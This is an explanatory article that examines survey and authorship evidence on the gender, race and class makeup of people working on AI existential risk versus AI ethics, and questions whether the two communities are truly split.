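# Who Worries About Existential Risk from AI and Who About Present Harms: The Demographic Evidence and Whether the Split Is Real

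## The claim and the different things "split" can mean

Existential risk from AI is the risk that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Present harms are the damage AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, surveillance, fraud, misinformation and lost work. Researchers, campaigners and officials disagree about how much attention each deserves. Since about 2016, the debate has included the claim that those who warn of extinction are mostly white, male and well-off, while women and people of colour lead the work on present harms. Commentators often call this division a split, but the word covers several claims. Some could be true while others are false, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

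### The claim and the replies to it

Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, gave the claim its best-known form in a 2016 New York Times essay, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. The essay opens with warnings from the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that outthink people, and calls the hand-wringing "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Crawford described the loudest voices on superintelligence as "affluent white men" (the passage was reprinted by Boing Boing). She suggested that a machine at the top of the food chain might be the biggest threat to them, but that for people who already face bias, "the threats are here". Her claim covers only the loudest voices, not everyone who worries about superintelligence.

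Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, has objected that some arguments about existential risk amount to waiting until the most privileged people are in danger before counting a risk as big. She said that low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people are already at risk (quoted in Belshaw, *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*).

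In June 2023 *Nature*'s editors wrote that talk of doomsday lets a "homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the conversation while other communities are absent. The AI Now Institute republished the passage, which also quotes the institute's director, Amba Kak, on how letters from industry leaders define who counts as an expert. The passage describes the group by occupation and does not mention race or sex. The editors' complaint would therefore hold even if the executives were demographically mixed, while Crawford's does not depend on the worriers working for companies.

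The claim now also comes from people close to the safety field. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reports first-hand on a March 2026 protest against the AI race outside the offices of the AI company Anthropic, and describes the crowd as "mostly men, very earnest, and nearly all white". This was a single crowd of at most a couple of hundred people.

Those who reject this picture have mostly not addressed its demographic claims. Robert Hart, in Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, replied to Crawford and other critics that nobody has to choose between the two concerns. He noted that Bostrom's case never depended on superintelligence being close. He also said the critics had offered intuition but no evidence for the distraction argument, which holds that attention to existential risk takes attention, money or political will from present harms.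 Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Matthew Connelly, its director at the time, made a similar reply to the *Nature* editorial in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). They thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once, and added a rule from safety engineering that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it.

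Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), came closer to answering the editors' complaint about occupation. They had helped to word and gather signatures for the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and they pointed out that most signatories were academics outside industry. They also argued that both kinds of danger arise because developers do not know how to build systems that reliably do what they intend, and because competition rewards firms that release systems before checking them. One of their examples is a health-care algorithm that discriminated against Black patients because it used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, and less had been spent on them.

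All of these replies dispute the conclusions drawn from the worriers' demographics, and none disputes the demographics themselves. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) comes closest to a demographic rebuttal. It calls the two-camp picture a false binary and observes that members of many demographic groups, and people on the political left and right, take uncontrollable AI seriously. This doesn't show that the group is balanced, since a group can include some of everyone and still be heavily lopsided. The paper also concedes that differences in background and relative privilege may partly explain why the two sides hold different values. In a July 2023 post excerpted by OODA Loop, the linguist Emily Bender, who is on the ethics side, rejected talk of a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics as ahistorical.

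### Two communities and a movement

The AI ethics community works on the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI systems in use. It is fairly easy to study because it has two main conferences, both founded in 2018. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected all 1,770 papers from the two conferences for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. The dominant subject was discrimination, especially bias in automated decisions. Other common subjects were facial recognition and the lack of any way for people to appeal against automated decisions.

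The AI safety community consists of people who work on preventing AI from causing catastrophe, though much safety research concerns ordinary reliability. It has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to assemble 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from the output of 35 organisations and some individual researchers. Any count of the people in the field similarly depends on whom the counter includes. Working in safety also doesn't imply a fear of extinction. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, reports that only a very small fraction of 383 peer-reviewed safety papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and that about two-thirds proposed or tested concrete fixes. That count probably understates the worry, because much of the newest safety work appears as preprints and blog posts, and a researcher who studies how to read a model's internal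 workings may be motivated by extinction risk without mentioning it.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Its members compare causes by expected value, which multiplies how much good an outcome would do by the chance of bringing it about. A small reduction in the chance of an enormous loss can therefore outrank a certain but modest benefit, which is how pandemics, nuclear war and AI became EA causes. Many members also hold longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration, or one of the most important, in deciding what to do. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, describes a talk in which the computer scientist Sam Bowman said that most advocates of AI safety came from the communities around EA, existential risk and longtermism. Ahmed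 added that a growing number of newcomers had no ties to these communities. EA has supplied much of AI safety's early talent and money, so if EA skews male and white, AI safety could inherit the skew through recruitment alone, whatever men and women in general think about AI.

### Four claims in one word

The plainest meaning of "split" is that the two communities contain different shares of women, people of colour and well-off people. Relevant evidence includes surveys of members and counts of the names on papers and open letters. The evidence has to cover both communities, because even a very lopsided figure for the safety field alone cannot show that the ethics field is different.

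A second meaning is a split in opinion, where each person holds one worry or the other. The right test is to ask the same people about both worries and compare their answers. If the worries compete, people who score high on one will tend to score low on the other. If a general wariness of AI underlies both, the scores will rise together. Individual cases show only that a person can mix the two. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes one such case from an October picnic about AI risk. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches AI agents at a software company, supported international cooperation to slow the AI race but preferred to argue from hacking incidents and misuse that had already happened.

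"Split" can also mean that the two communities do not work together. The natural evidence is co-authorship, citations and shared events, but the numbers need to be compared with what chance would produce. If the members of two equally large groups paired off at random, half of all pairs would be cross-group. If one group were four times as large as the other, only 32 per cent would be (twice 0.8 times 0.2). A low share of cross-group papers therefore proves little without that comparison.

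Similar subject matter doesn't show that researchers in the two fields collaborate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared titles and abstracts by year and found the two literatures growing more alike, with safety papers moving towards the ethics average. They caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform. Even if the convergence is real, groups can share a conference and sit on parallel panels without ever engaging with each other's work, which they call "compartmentalized coexistence".

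The fourth meaning of "split" is competition between the two causes, which the distraction argument depends on. Testing for it means estimating how one cause would have fared without the other. Experiments can do this for attention, by showing some people warnings of extinction and then measuring everyone's concern about present harms. Competition for money is harder to test. Hart cites Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which also studies AI's nearer effects and opened with $13 million secured largely through the work of its sister centre on existential risk. One grant can't show whether the causes generally compete for money, but in this case concern about existential risk helped bring money in. Transformer reported that people in AI safety have long had the opposite fear, that popular concerns about jobs or data centres would push existential risk out of legislation.

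Each of these claims can be true or false regardless of the others. For example, two communities could have the same demographic makeup and still fight over grants, or have quite different makeups and regularly write papers together.

### "Near-term" and "long-term"

The commonest labels for the two sides make matters worse. In 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum distinguished "presentists", who want attention on existing and near-term AI, from "futurists", who want it on radically transformative AI. Many others have written simply of near-term and long-term camps. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how writers used those two terms and found four distinctions bundled together:

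- capabilities: whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones;
- impacts: whether to study effects on society now or much further into the future;
- certainty: whether to favour well-understood problems or speculative ones;
- extremity: whether to consider harms of every size or to give priority to the largest.

Each of the four scales is a matter of degree. Writers switch between them, sometimes within a single definition. One guide to AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society faces today, but long-term issues by the power of the technology. Placing three familiar worries on the four scales shows how little the two labels capture.

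| Worry | AI system | When the harm falls | Certainty | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software that marks down women | Today's | Now | Well understood | Limited to applicants |
| Automated decisions that entrench inequality for generations | Today's | Far into the future | Uncertain | Large |
| Losing control of superhuman AI within ten years | Far beyond today's | Soon | Uncertain | Extreme |

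Entrenched inequality is a long-term effect of present technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the binary had led researchers to neglect work on such effects, and they placed most of their own research in this category.

They say that disagreements about values and facts underlie the four scales. Some people think we owe more to those alive today than to future generations, or that the worst-off come first. Someone who puts the worst-off first will probably work on social justice, however certain or speculative the alternatives are. People also disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether anyone can usefully prepare for systems that do not exist. The AI researcher Andrew Ng doubted that such work could be productive, comparing worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Dividing people into two camps hides these differences and leads to bad arguments. For example,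 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Two defenders of Bostrom replied that his argument did not assume it would come soon.

"Long-term" has since become a poor description even of when the danger is supposed to arrive. In November 2023 Ahmed wrote that the existential risk behind that month's AI Safety Summit in Britain lay "hundreds of years from now". But a few months earlier Brauner and Chan had explained that many researchers signed the extinction statement because they feared uncontrollable AI "within this decade or the next ones". They cited Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI, who expected AI to broadly surpass human cognitive abilities within five to 20 years. Bristow and colleagues reject the label for this reason. They also reject "near-term", since bias and discrimination will persist for the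 foreseeable future.

Some activists now plan their lives around a much shorter timeline. Elliot Callender, a protest organiser, told Marketplace at the San Francisco picnic that he steps into crosswalks while cars are still coming because, with so little time left, saving ten seconds is worth the tiny risk. His remark is not a forecast, but his concern is about the near future. It doesn't require longtermism, since a person who expects everyone now living to die within ten years has reason to object without considering future generations. A survey that asks people to weigh "long-term" against "near-term" risks may therefore measure their patience or their view of future people rather than their opinion of extinction.

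### Positions in neither camp

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, hypothesise that AI of the kind already in use, or likely within a decade, is an existential risk factor. They take this concept from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor may not be an existential catastrophe itself, but it makes one more likely or weakens our response to one. A war between great powers is the usual example, since it could push governments towards nuclear or biological weapons. They also use Ord's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes a permanent dystopia as well as extinction.

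They trace several routes:

- Rivalry between states over AI could become an arms race. That would raise the chance of nuclear war, and it would tempt developers to cut corners on the safety of more advanced systems.
- Surveillance tools could help a repressive government make itself permanent, which on Ord's definition is an existential catastrophe without a single death.
- Recommendation algorithms that spread falsehoods and harden political divisions could leave a country unable to agree on how to meet a pandemic or climate change.

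Of these, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen judged rivalry between states the most important, because it bears on five of the six sources of existential risk they considered. They called such comparisons speculative and did not estimate the probability of any route. For the demographic question, the paper is mainly useful for testing whether present harm and existential risk are separate categories. A researcher who studies facial recognition because it might lock in tyranny works on both, and a survey that allows only one answer will misclassify her.

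Other positions also fit poorly into the two camps. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* agrees with effective altruists that governments prepare far too little for catastrophes such as pandemics and large cyberattacks, but it rejects both longtermism and the arguments for existential risk from AI. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide written amid the public alarm of September 2026, lists several factions, including "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance faster. A study that compares only AI safety with AI ethics leaves out people who hold these other positions.

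### Terms for reading the numbers

A base rate is how common a trait is in the population a group is drawn from. Suppose a quarter of the staff at a safety laboratory are women. That is about half the share of women among all adults. But if the laboratory hires only people with doctorates in machine learning, and a quarter of those people are women, then its staff matches its hiring pool, and the causes of the shortage lie earlier, in schools and universities. Similarly, if AI ethics recruits from law and sociology as well as computing, and law and sociology have more women than computing does, the field's higher share of women may have little to do with views about AI.

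Knowing the base rates also helps readers avoid confusing the share of worried people who are men with the share of men who are worried. Suppose a town has 5,000 women and 5,000 men, and 1,600 of the women and 1,400 of the men fear extinction from AI. Ten residents work on preventing it for a living, and eight of them are men. Most of the professionals are men, even though women in the town are more likely to be worried.

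Self-selection is the distortion that arises when people choose whether to join a group or answer a survey. A questionnaire posted on an EA forum reaches people who read the forum, and the keenest readers are the most likely to fill it in. Non-response is a related problem in surveys that start from a fixed list, because the people who never reply may differ from those who do. Suppose researchers write to 500 men and 500 women, and a fifth of the men but only a tenth of the women answer. They get replies from 100 men and 50 women, so an evenly balanced profession appears to be two-thirds male. Sending more invitations would not help, because the larger sample would have the same error.

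Salience is how readily a worry comes to mind, or whether a person ranks it first, rather than whether they agree with it when asked. A person can honestly name job losses as the biggest problem with AI and also agree that preventing extinction should be a global priority. Few people may therefore mention extinction unprompted in one poll even though most call it a serious risk in another.

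## Surveys of people committed to reducing existential risk

Better demographic data exist for effective altruism than for AI safety, so this section starts there. The EA Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, has results going back to 2014 and had 2,078 respondents in 2024. Of those who gave a gender in 2024, 68.8 per cent were men, 26.3 per cent were women, and 4.9 per cent were non-binary or described themselves in another way. Three-quarters of respondents were white, and the median age of all respondents was 31. Politically, 70 per cent leaned left and 4.5 per cent leaned right.

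The familiar description therefore fits the movement on sex and race, but it is harder to tell whether its members are well-off. Of the respondents who named a university, almost 30 per cent had attended one ranked in the top 25, and almost 80 per cent had attended one in the top 200. People with degrees from such universities often come from comfortable backgrounds or earn good salaries, but a degree is not a measure of either, and nearly a quarter of respondents were still students.

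| Year | Men | Women | White | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 75.9% | 22.5% | – | 25 |
| 2017 | 71.8% | 26.1% | 88.5% | 27 |
| 2018 | 67.9% | 29.8% | 83.4% | 28 |
| 2020 | 70.5% | 26.5% | 81.5% | 27 |
| 2022 | 66.2% | 29.3% | 78.0% | 29 |
| 2024 | 68.8% | 26.3% | 75.0% | 31 |

The male share fell in the early years and has moved between 66 and 71 per cent since 2018. The racial makeup has changed more. Respondents who are not white rose from 11.5 per cent of the total in 2017 to 25 per cent in 2024, although Rethink Priorities describes the fall in the white share as small. People who joined recently are less likely to be men than people who joined early on. This could be because EA now recruits more women, or because women tend to leave sooner than men, which would leave fewer of them in the older cohorts.

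All these figures describe people who chose to answer. EA has no membership list to check them against, and Rethink Priorities suspects that less committed members are less likely to respond. The number of people answering the gender question fell from 3,245 in 2022 to 1,916 in 2024, so a change of two or three points in the share of women may only reflect who stopped responding.

### Who in the movement favours AI risk

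Many effective altruists care most about global poverty or farm animals, so those who worry about AI may differ demographically from the movement as a whole. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that about 70 per cent of respondents in 2024 rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and a similar share rated global health and poverty just as highly.

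The most detailed evidence on who favours which cause comes from the 2022 survey. In *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*, Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2024) analysed the answers of about 3,000 people who had rated each cause from 1 (no resources) to 5 (top priority). They scored each person by averaging the ratings for AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks, then subtracting the average for global poverty and mental health. They called the first set of causes longtermist and the second neartermist, but acknowledged that people may support either set for other reasons. They then used a regression to estimate how strongly each trait was associated with a higher score, holding the other traits equal.

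Of the traits tested, four predicted a preference for the longtermist causes: being more engaged in EA, being a man, being white and being younger. Engagement generally had the strongest association with this preference, and being white had a slight one.

Someone can get a high score of this kind by rating existential risks highly or by rating poverty and mental health low. The second is at least part of the explanation for men, who gave lower ratings to both of those causes and to animal welfare. Elsey and Moss do not list higher ratings of existential risks among the ways men differed. In 2024, women and non-binary respondents similarly rated climate change, mental health and global poverty higher than men did, and there is no mention of a gender gap on AI risk in the written results. The gender difference within EA may therefore have more to do with how people rate other causes than with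 how much they worry about AI.

Men were also more likely to support interventions with a low chance of a very large effect, and to say that the long-term future matters most in doing good. Agreement with these and two related ideas accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in people's preference for longtermist causes. A reader who commented on the results speculated that people who have suffered less may find it easier to put distant causes first, but the published results include no test of this. Moss, replying to a different reader, attributed the divide mainly to what people accept as good evidence, and less to how they feel about the near or distant future.

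Many respondents did not choose between the two sets of causes. Elsey and Moss found that 38 per cent gave their highest rating to a longtermist cause only, 21 per cent to a neartermist cause only, 26 per cent to at least one of each and 16 per cent to neither. About two in five of those who gave a longtermist cause their highest rating rated a neartermist cause equally highly.

However, the neartermist causes in these surveys are a poor proxy for concern about AI's present harms. An effective altruist who puts malaria ahead of AI risk has expressed no opinion about biased algorithms or facial recognition. The EA Survey can help to show who within the movement favours existential risk, but not whether those people care less than others about the damage AI already does.

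By 2024 the demographic differences looked weaker. Rethink Priorities had dropped the subtraction score and instead asked people what share of EA's resources should go to longtermist causes, near-term causes that help humans, near-term causes that help animals, and anything else. Being a man was associated with giving a slightly larger share to longtermist causes, but the researchers called this association marginal. Race and age made no substantial difference. Engagement again mattered most. Highly engaged respondents gave an average of 38.9 per cent to longtermist causes and 29.6 per cent to near-term human causes, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7 and 45.8 per cent respectively.

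Because the measure changed, these results do not show that the gap closed in two years. Dividing a budget forces respondents to take from one cause to give to another, whereas on a scale from 1 to 5 they can give every cause the top score. Rethink Priorities itself warned against treating the new measure as a replacement for the old one.

Engagement is also an imperfect measure of commitment. The top of the scale refers to leading an EA group or working at an EA organisation, so a person who gives generously to health charities from an ordinary job may count as less engaged. When a reader raised this objection to the 2022 results, Moss agreed that engagement is not the same as commitment, but replied that people who had taken a well-known EA pledge to donate part of their income also leaned towards longtermist causes. The movement's jobs and funding have favoured AI safety, which may explain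 part of the link between engagement and support for longtermist causes.

### The alignment researchers of 2024

In spring 2024, AE Studio, a company that does its own AI safety research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, and about 250 effective altruists not involved in technical alignment. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. The alignment researchers were mostly under 30 and 84 per cent male, while the effective altruists were mostly over 30 and 60 per cent male.

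Men have never made up more than 76 per cent of respondents to the EA Survey, and they made up 69 per cent in the same year as AE Studio's survey. If AI safety had simply inherited its male majority from EA, the share of men among alignment researchers should have been similar. The extra skew has to come from somewhere else, and computing is the obvious candidate.

The incentive for taking part may have skewed the sample. AE Studio offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent, and 37 of the 93 donations it lists from the alignment survey went to AI Safety Camp, a training programme that had said publicly it was short of money. One respondent said he had found the survey through the programme's chat channel, wanted the donation to go to the programme, and wasn't sure he had done enough to count as an alignment researcher. AE Studio replied that only seven of 124 participants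 had said they were involved with the programme, and that about 80 per cent of the sample had funding for their work.

Who counts as a researcher can change the results. The same respondent found in AE Studio's data that about 55 per cent of those who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with about 75 per cent of those who had not. AE Studio also reported that female researchers held noticeably different views from male researchers about the aims of the field, but this finding is based on the answers of roughly a dozen women.

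### Why two samples of effective altruists disagreed

The effective altruists AE Studio surveyed considered global health and animal welfare more promising causes than AI risk. In the EA Survey, AI risk and global health ranked about equally, and animal welfare ranked below both in 2022. AE Studio's respondents had expected a result closer to the EA Survey's. They predicted that other effective altruists would rate AI and other existential risks 4.43 out of 5 on average, but the actual average was 3.84.

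AE Studio and Moss disagreed about the reason. AE Studio suggested that its respondents were more active than the EA Survey's, since it had looked for people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. Moss replied that more active respondents would push the result the other way, because in his data the people who worked at EA organisations or directly on a cause gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority. The wording may also have contributed, because a person can call every cause "promising" without saying that each should receive resources.

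A simpler explanation is that AE Studio had removed many of AI risk's strongest supporters by sending technical alignment researchers to the other survey. Suppose 50 effective altruists favour AI, 50 favour global health, and 20 of those who favour AI work on alignment. Without those 20, global health leads by 50 to 30, although nobody has changed their mind.

The exclusion would also help to explain why this sample had a smaller share of men than the EA Survey. Combining AE Studio's two groups gives about 255 men among 375 people, or 68 per cent, almost exactly the EA Survey's figure. The match is partly luck, since nothing ensured that the groups' sizes reflected their real proportions in the movement, but combining them does raise the share of men, as one would expect.

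Recruiting through forum posts probably distorted the sample further, since who happens to see a post or share it with friends can tilt a group of 250. The donations suggest that the sample included unusually many animal advocates. Of the 164 donations that AE Studio lists from its EA survey, 81 went to animal charities and only 17 to a fund for the long-term future. In the 2024 EA Survey, respondents wanted about 24 per cent of resources to go to near-term animal causes. The EA Survey is also a volunteer sample, but it is much larger and includes the alignment researchers, so it is the better guide to what the movement as a whole thinks.

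### What share of men to expect

The alignment field, at 84 per cent male, is far more male than the general population but close to AI research, the much narrower pool from which most alignment researchers come. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, of whom 81 per cent were men and 18 per cent women.

AE Studio's figure of 84 per cent comes from only 125 people, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 78 to 90 per cent. That range includes the 81 per cent for AI researchers in general, so this comparison does not show that alignment researchers are more likely to be male.

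A group can be overwhelmingly male even when men and women are equally likely to hold the view that leads people to join it. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 AI researchers, 810 are men and 190 are women. If ten per cent of the men and ten per cent of the women are so worried about extinction that they go to work on preventing it, the new group will contain 81 men and 19 women, the same proportions as the field.

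The share of women is less reassuring. AE Studio reported that men outnumbered women almost nine to one. If 84 per cent of the sample were men, then nine or ten per cent were women, or about 12 people, and the rest presumably were non-binary or gave no gender. The 95 per cent interval for 12 in 125 is about 6 to 16 per cent, which is below the 18 per cent that O'Donovan and colleagues found.

In the imaginary profession, a ratio of nine men to one woman would mean that 81 men and nine women had joined the group. That would be ten per cent of the men but fewer than five per cent of the women, so men would be about twice as likely to join. This could reflect a difference in worry, but it could equally reflect who hears about the jobs, who feels welcome, or who reads LessWrong.

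Neither comparison settles the matter, because both surveys relied on volunteers and the intervals account for chance but not for self-selection. About ten more women in AE Studio's sample would have closed the gap. Still, the figures suggest that most of the male majority among alignment researchers already exists among AI researchers, and that the share of women is lower among alignment researchers by roughly half at most.

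There is no equivalent calculation for race, because O'Donovan and colleagues reported where researchers worked but gave no racial breakdown.

### Newer entrants

The best recent figures come from MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people per round with experienced AI safety researchers. Its *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives the gender of applicants in four rounds, the latest in summer 2026, and the proportion who met the mentors' standard. The shares of men and women below come from the paper's counts.

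| Round | Applicants counted | Men | Women | Men who met the standard | Women who met the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 517 | 72.9% | 24.4% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| 8.0 | 845 | 70.7% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| 9.0 | 700 | 69.1% | 29.3% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 1,373 | 66.9% | 31.3% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

The share of women among applicants rose in every round, and the change looks larger when earlier figures are included. Men outnumbered women by 4.6 to 1 among applicants for winter 2023–24, by 2.6 to 1 for summer 2024, and by 2.1 to 1 for summer 2026. Women were selected at a slightly higher rate than men in two of the four rounds and at a slightly lower rate in the other two, and each difference is small enough to be chance.

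Women made up 31 per cent of the 2026 applicants, compared with 18 per cent of the AI researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed. This counts against the idea that women interested in AI generally avoid work on its largest dangers. But the two groups aren't directly comparable, because the fellowship attracts people early in their careers, when the pool may include more women, and it also has tracks in policy and governance. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied, so the gender figures leave out more than a third of them. MATS adds that it can't tell whether the trend came from its own efforts or from a change in who is interested in the field, and that its figures on race are too incomplete to support many conclusions.

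The field's senior ranks have been much more heavily male. In winter 2023–24, men outnumbered women by 4 to 1 among the fellows but by 12 to 1 among the mentors. If the newer applicants stay, the imbalance among senior people should shrink, but only over several years.

The gender balance also varies by type of work. Among 719 applicants in two rounds from 2024, men were most over-represented among those interested in mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside an AI model), and women among those interested in AI governance. AE Studio's alignment survey covered only technical researchers, so it probably missed part of the safety community where women are more common.

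### Readers who are not all worried

LessWrong's 2024 survey, one of two reader surveys that cover people around the field, had 279 respondents. By sex at birth, 91.6 per cent were male. By gender, 81 per cent were men, 12 per cent were women, and the rest were non-binary or gave another answer. Because the two male shares differ by about ten points, anyone comparing communities has to check which question each survey used. The figures also help to explain AE Studio's results, since it recruited partly on LessWrong. The alignment researchers in its sample had a similar mix, with relatively few women and a male share close to that of AI researchers in general.

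A far larger survey, *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), drew 5,975 responses from readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog that shares many readers with LessWrong. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares these readers with American adults in the long-running General Social Survey, though its author warns that AI wrote much of the analysis code. The readers were 87.8 per cent male and 86.8 per cent white, and half had a graduate or professional degree, compared with 14 per cent of the American sample.

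The most striking racial difference is in the share of Black people, who made up 17.6 per cent of the American sample but only 0.6 per cent of the blog's readers. White people made up 70.3 per cent of the American sample, and their share of the readership was about 16 points higher. EA's white share, at 75 per cent, is close to the American sample's, but that figure alone reveals little about which groups are missing. These comparisons are rough, because many of the blog's readers and EA's members live outside the United States.

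Readers of Astral Codex Ten closely fit the stereotype of people who worry about existential risk from AI, but most of them are not worried about it. When surveyed, 26 per cent said they were somewhat worried and 17 per cent extremely worried, while 22 per cent were neutral and 35 per cent had little or no worry. The published figures don't break the answers down by sex, but even if every worried reader were a man, only about 49 per cent of the men would be worried. Astral Codex Ten has released the answers of about 5,500 respondents who agreed to share them, so anyone can check whether its male readers worry more than its female ones.

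## Counts of authors and signatories

No organisation regularly surveys the AI ethics community the way Rethink Priorities surveys effective altruists. Researchers have to infer its make-up from public records, mainly the names on papers at its two main conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). They can guess gender from a name and, less reliably, race, but not income. No one appears to have measured how well-off AI ethics researchers are.

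### Authors at the ethics conferences

In 2021 Acuna and Liang, in *Are AI Ethics Conferences Different and More Diverse*, compared 381 papers from FAccT and AIES with 14,179 papers from ten large computer science conferences, all from 2018 to 2020. They built a language model to predict each author's gender and race from their name. It classified 67.6 per cent of authors at the ethics conferences as men, compared with 78.8 per cent at the others. By this estimate, women made up about 32 per cent of authors at the ethics conferences and 21 per cent at the others.

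The results for race do not fit the usual claim. The model classified 52 per cent of authors at the ethics conferences as white, compared with 37 per cent at the computer science conferences. It classified 3.4 and 2.7 per cent respectively as Black, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Much of the gap in the white share probably comes from geography. Chinese institutions accounted for 19 per cent of authorships at the computer science conferences but only eight authorships at the ethics conferences. If nearly all the authors at Chinese institutions were Asian, leaving them out would raise the white share at the computer science conferences from 37 to about 46 per cent, closing more than half of the gap. The Black share there would rise to 3.3 per cent, almost the same as at the ethics conferences.

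The ethics authors were much less white than respondents to the 2020 EA Survey but only slightly less male. The comparison is rough because the ethics authors' race and gender were guessed, while the survey respondents reported their own. The difference in the share of men is larger when the ethics authors are compared with the alignment researchers surveyed in 2024, 84 per cent of whom were men.

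Tafesse spent a year studying the experiences of people of colour at three major AI ethics conferences for the research institute Data & Society. In *Blooming in Muddy Waters*, she reports that scholars of colour have done much to set the field's research agenda but remain underrepresented among attendees. If "leading" means setting the agenda, people of colour could lead the work on present harms even though Acuna and Liang found a white majority among the authors.

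For *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) analysed the FAccT conference's papers and emailed a questionnaire to 918 of its authors, reviewers and organisers. Only 60 replied. Of the 55 who said whether they belonged to a marginalised or disadvantaged group, 23 (42 per cent) said yes. The question did not ask which group, so a yes could refer to race, sex, disability or something else. Self-selection could also have inflated the figure. If members of such groups were twice as likely as others to reply, they would make up only about 27 per cent of the people emailed.

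The same questionnaire asked about politics. Two-thirds of those who answered chose "liberal", and the most common answer among the rest was "socialist". None chose "conservative" or "libertarian". Effective altruists also lean left, so a simple left-right divide doesn't explain the difference between the communities.

The other study, *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023), reports that 84 per cent of 128 FAccT papers relied only on Western participants. That figure describes the people studied, not the researchers.

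A newer count, in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (Tint, 2026), covers natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. It searched the field's main archive for 15 topics and took the 50 highest-ranked authors for each. Women made up 34 per cent of the authors for "fairness", "bias" and "ethics", but an average of 18 per cent for the other 12 topics. The gap is too large to be chance, and because everyone counted publishes in NLP, it cannot come from comparing computer scientists with lawyers or sociologists. Authors at Asian institutions were again rarer on the ethics side, at 10 per cent compared with 27 per cent. The search favoured prolific authors, so these figures describe who leads the work.

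### How researchers guess from names

The simplest method is to look up each author's first name in a list of names whose usual gender is known, assign a gender if the name is strongly associated with one, and drop everybody else. *The State of NLP Literature* (2019) used this method and could classify the first author for only about 60 per cent of papers. Other researchers train a model on labelled names and give it further information, such as the author's country. *Women, artificial intelligence, and key positions in collaboration networks* (2022) used a model of this kind, which was right for 96 per cent of a sample of 1,000 authors whom the researchers checked by hand.

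Both methods allow only two genders, so a non-binary author is either mislabeled or left out of the count. An author who publishes under initials has no first name to look up. Gender is hard to infer from Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet, and *The State of NLP Literature* leaves most of them out. Leaving them out would affect the count for a machine learning conference where authors from China are common much more than the count for an ethics conference that has almost none.

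Keeping doubtful names instead introduces errors, which tend to pull the result towards an even split. If a model mislabels one man in ten and one woman in ten, a field that is 80 per cent male will appear to be 74 per cent male. Acuna and Liang's model may therefore have understated the share of men, particularly at the computer science conferences, which had more authors with East Asian names.

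Guesses about race are even less reliable. Many Black Americans share surnames with white Americans, and estimates for small groups are especially prone to error. If a model wrongly labelled two per cent of all other authors as Black, those mistakes would account for more than half of the 3.4 per cent that Acuna and Liang reported. Their finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the true shares are equal.

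Some researchers refuse on ethical grounds to guess gender from names. Tint looked for the pronouns used in biographies and news articles and found them for all but one author, but this meant checking about 750 people by hand. *Voices of Her* (2023) covers 78,066 AI scholars with at least 100 citations and leaves about half unclassified for lack of good evidence.

| Source | People counted | Method | Women |
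|---|---|---|---|
| Acuna and Liang | Authors at FAccT and AIES | Names | 32% |
| Acuna and Liang | Authors at ten computer science conferences | Names | 21% |
| Tint | Leading NLP authors on fairness, bias and ethics | Pronouns | 34% |
| Tint | Leading NLP authors on other topics | Pronouns | 18% |
| *Voices of Her* | AI scholars with at least 100 citations | No guessing from names or photographs | 18% |
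| *Women, artificial intelligence, and key positions in collaboration networks* | Authors of AI articles, 2000–2019 | Names | 27% |

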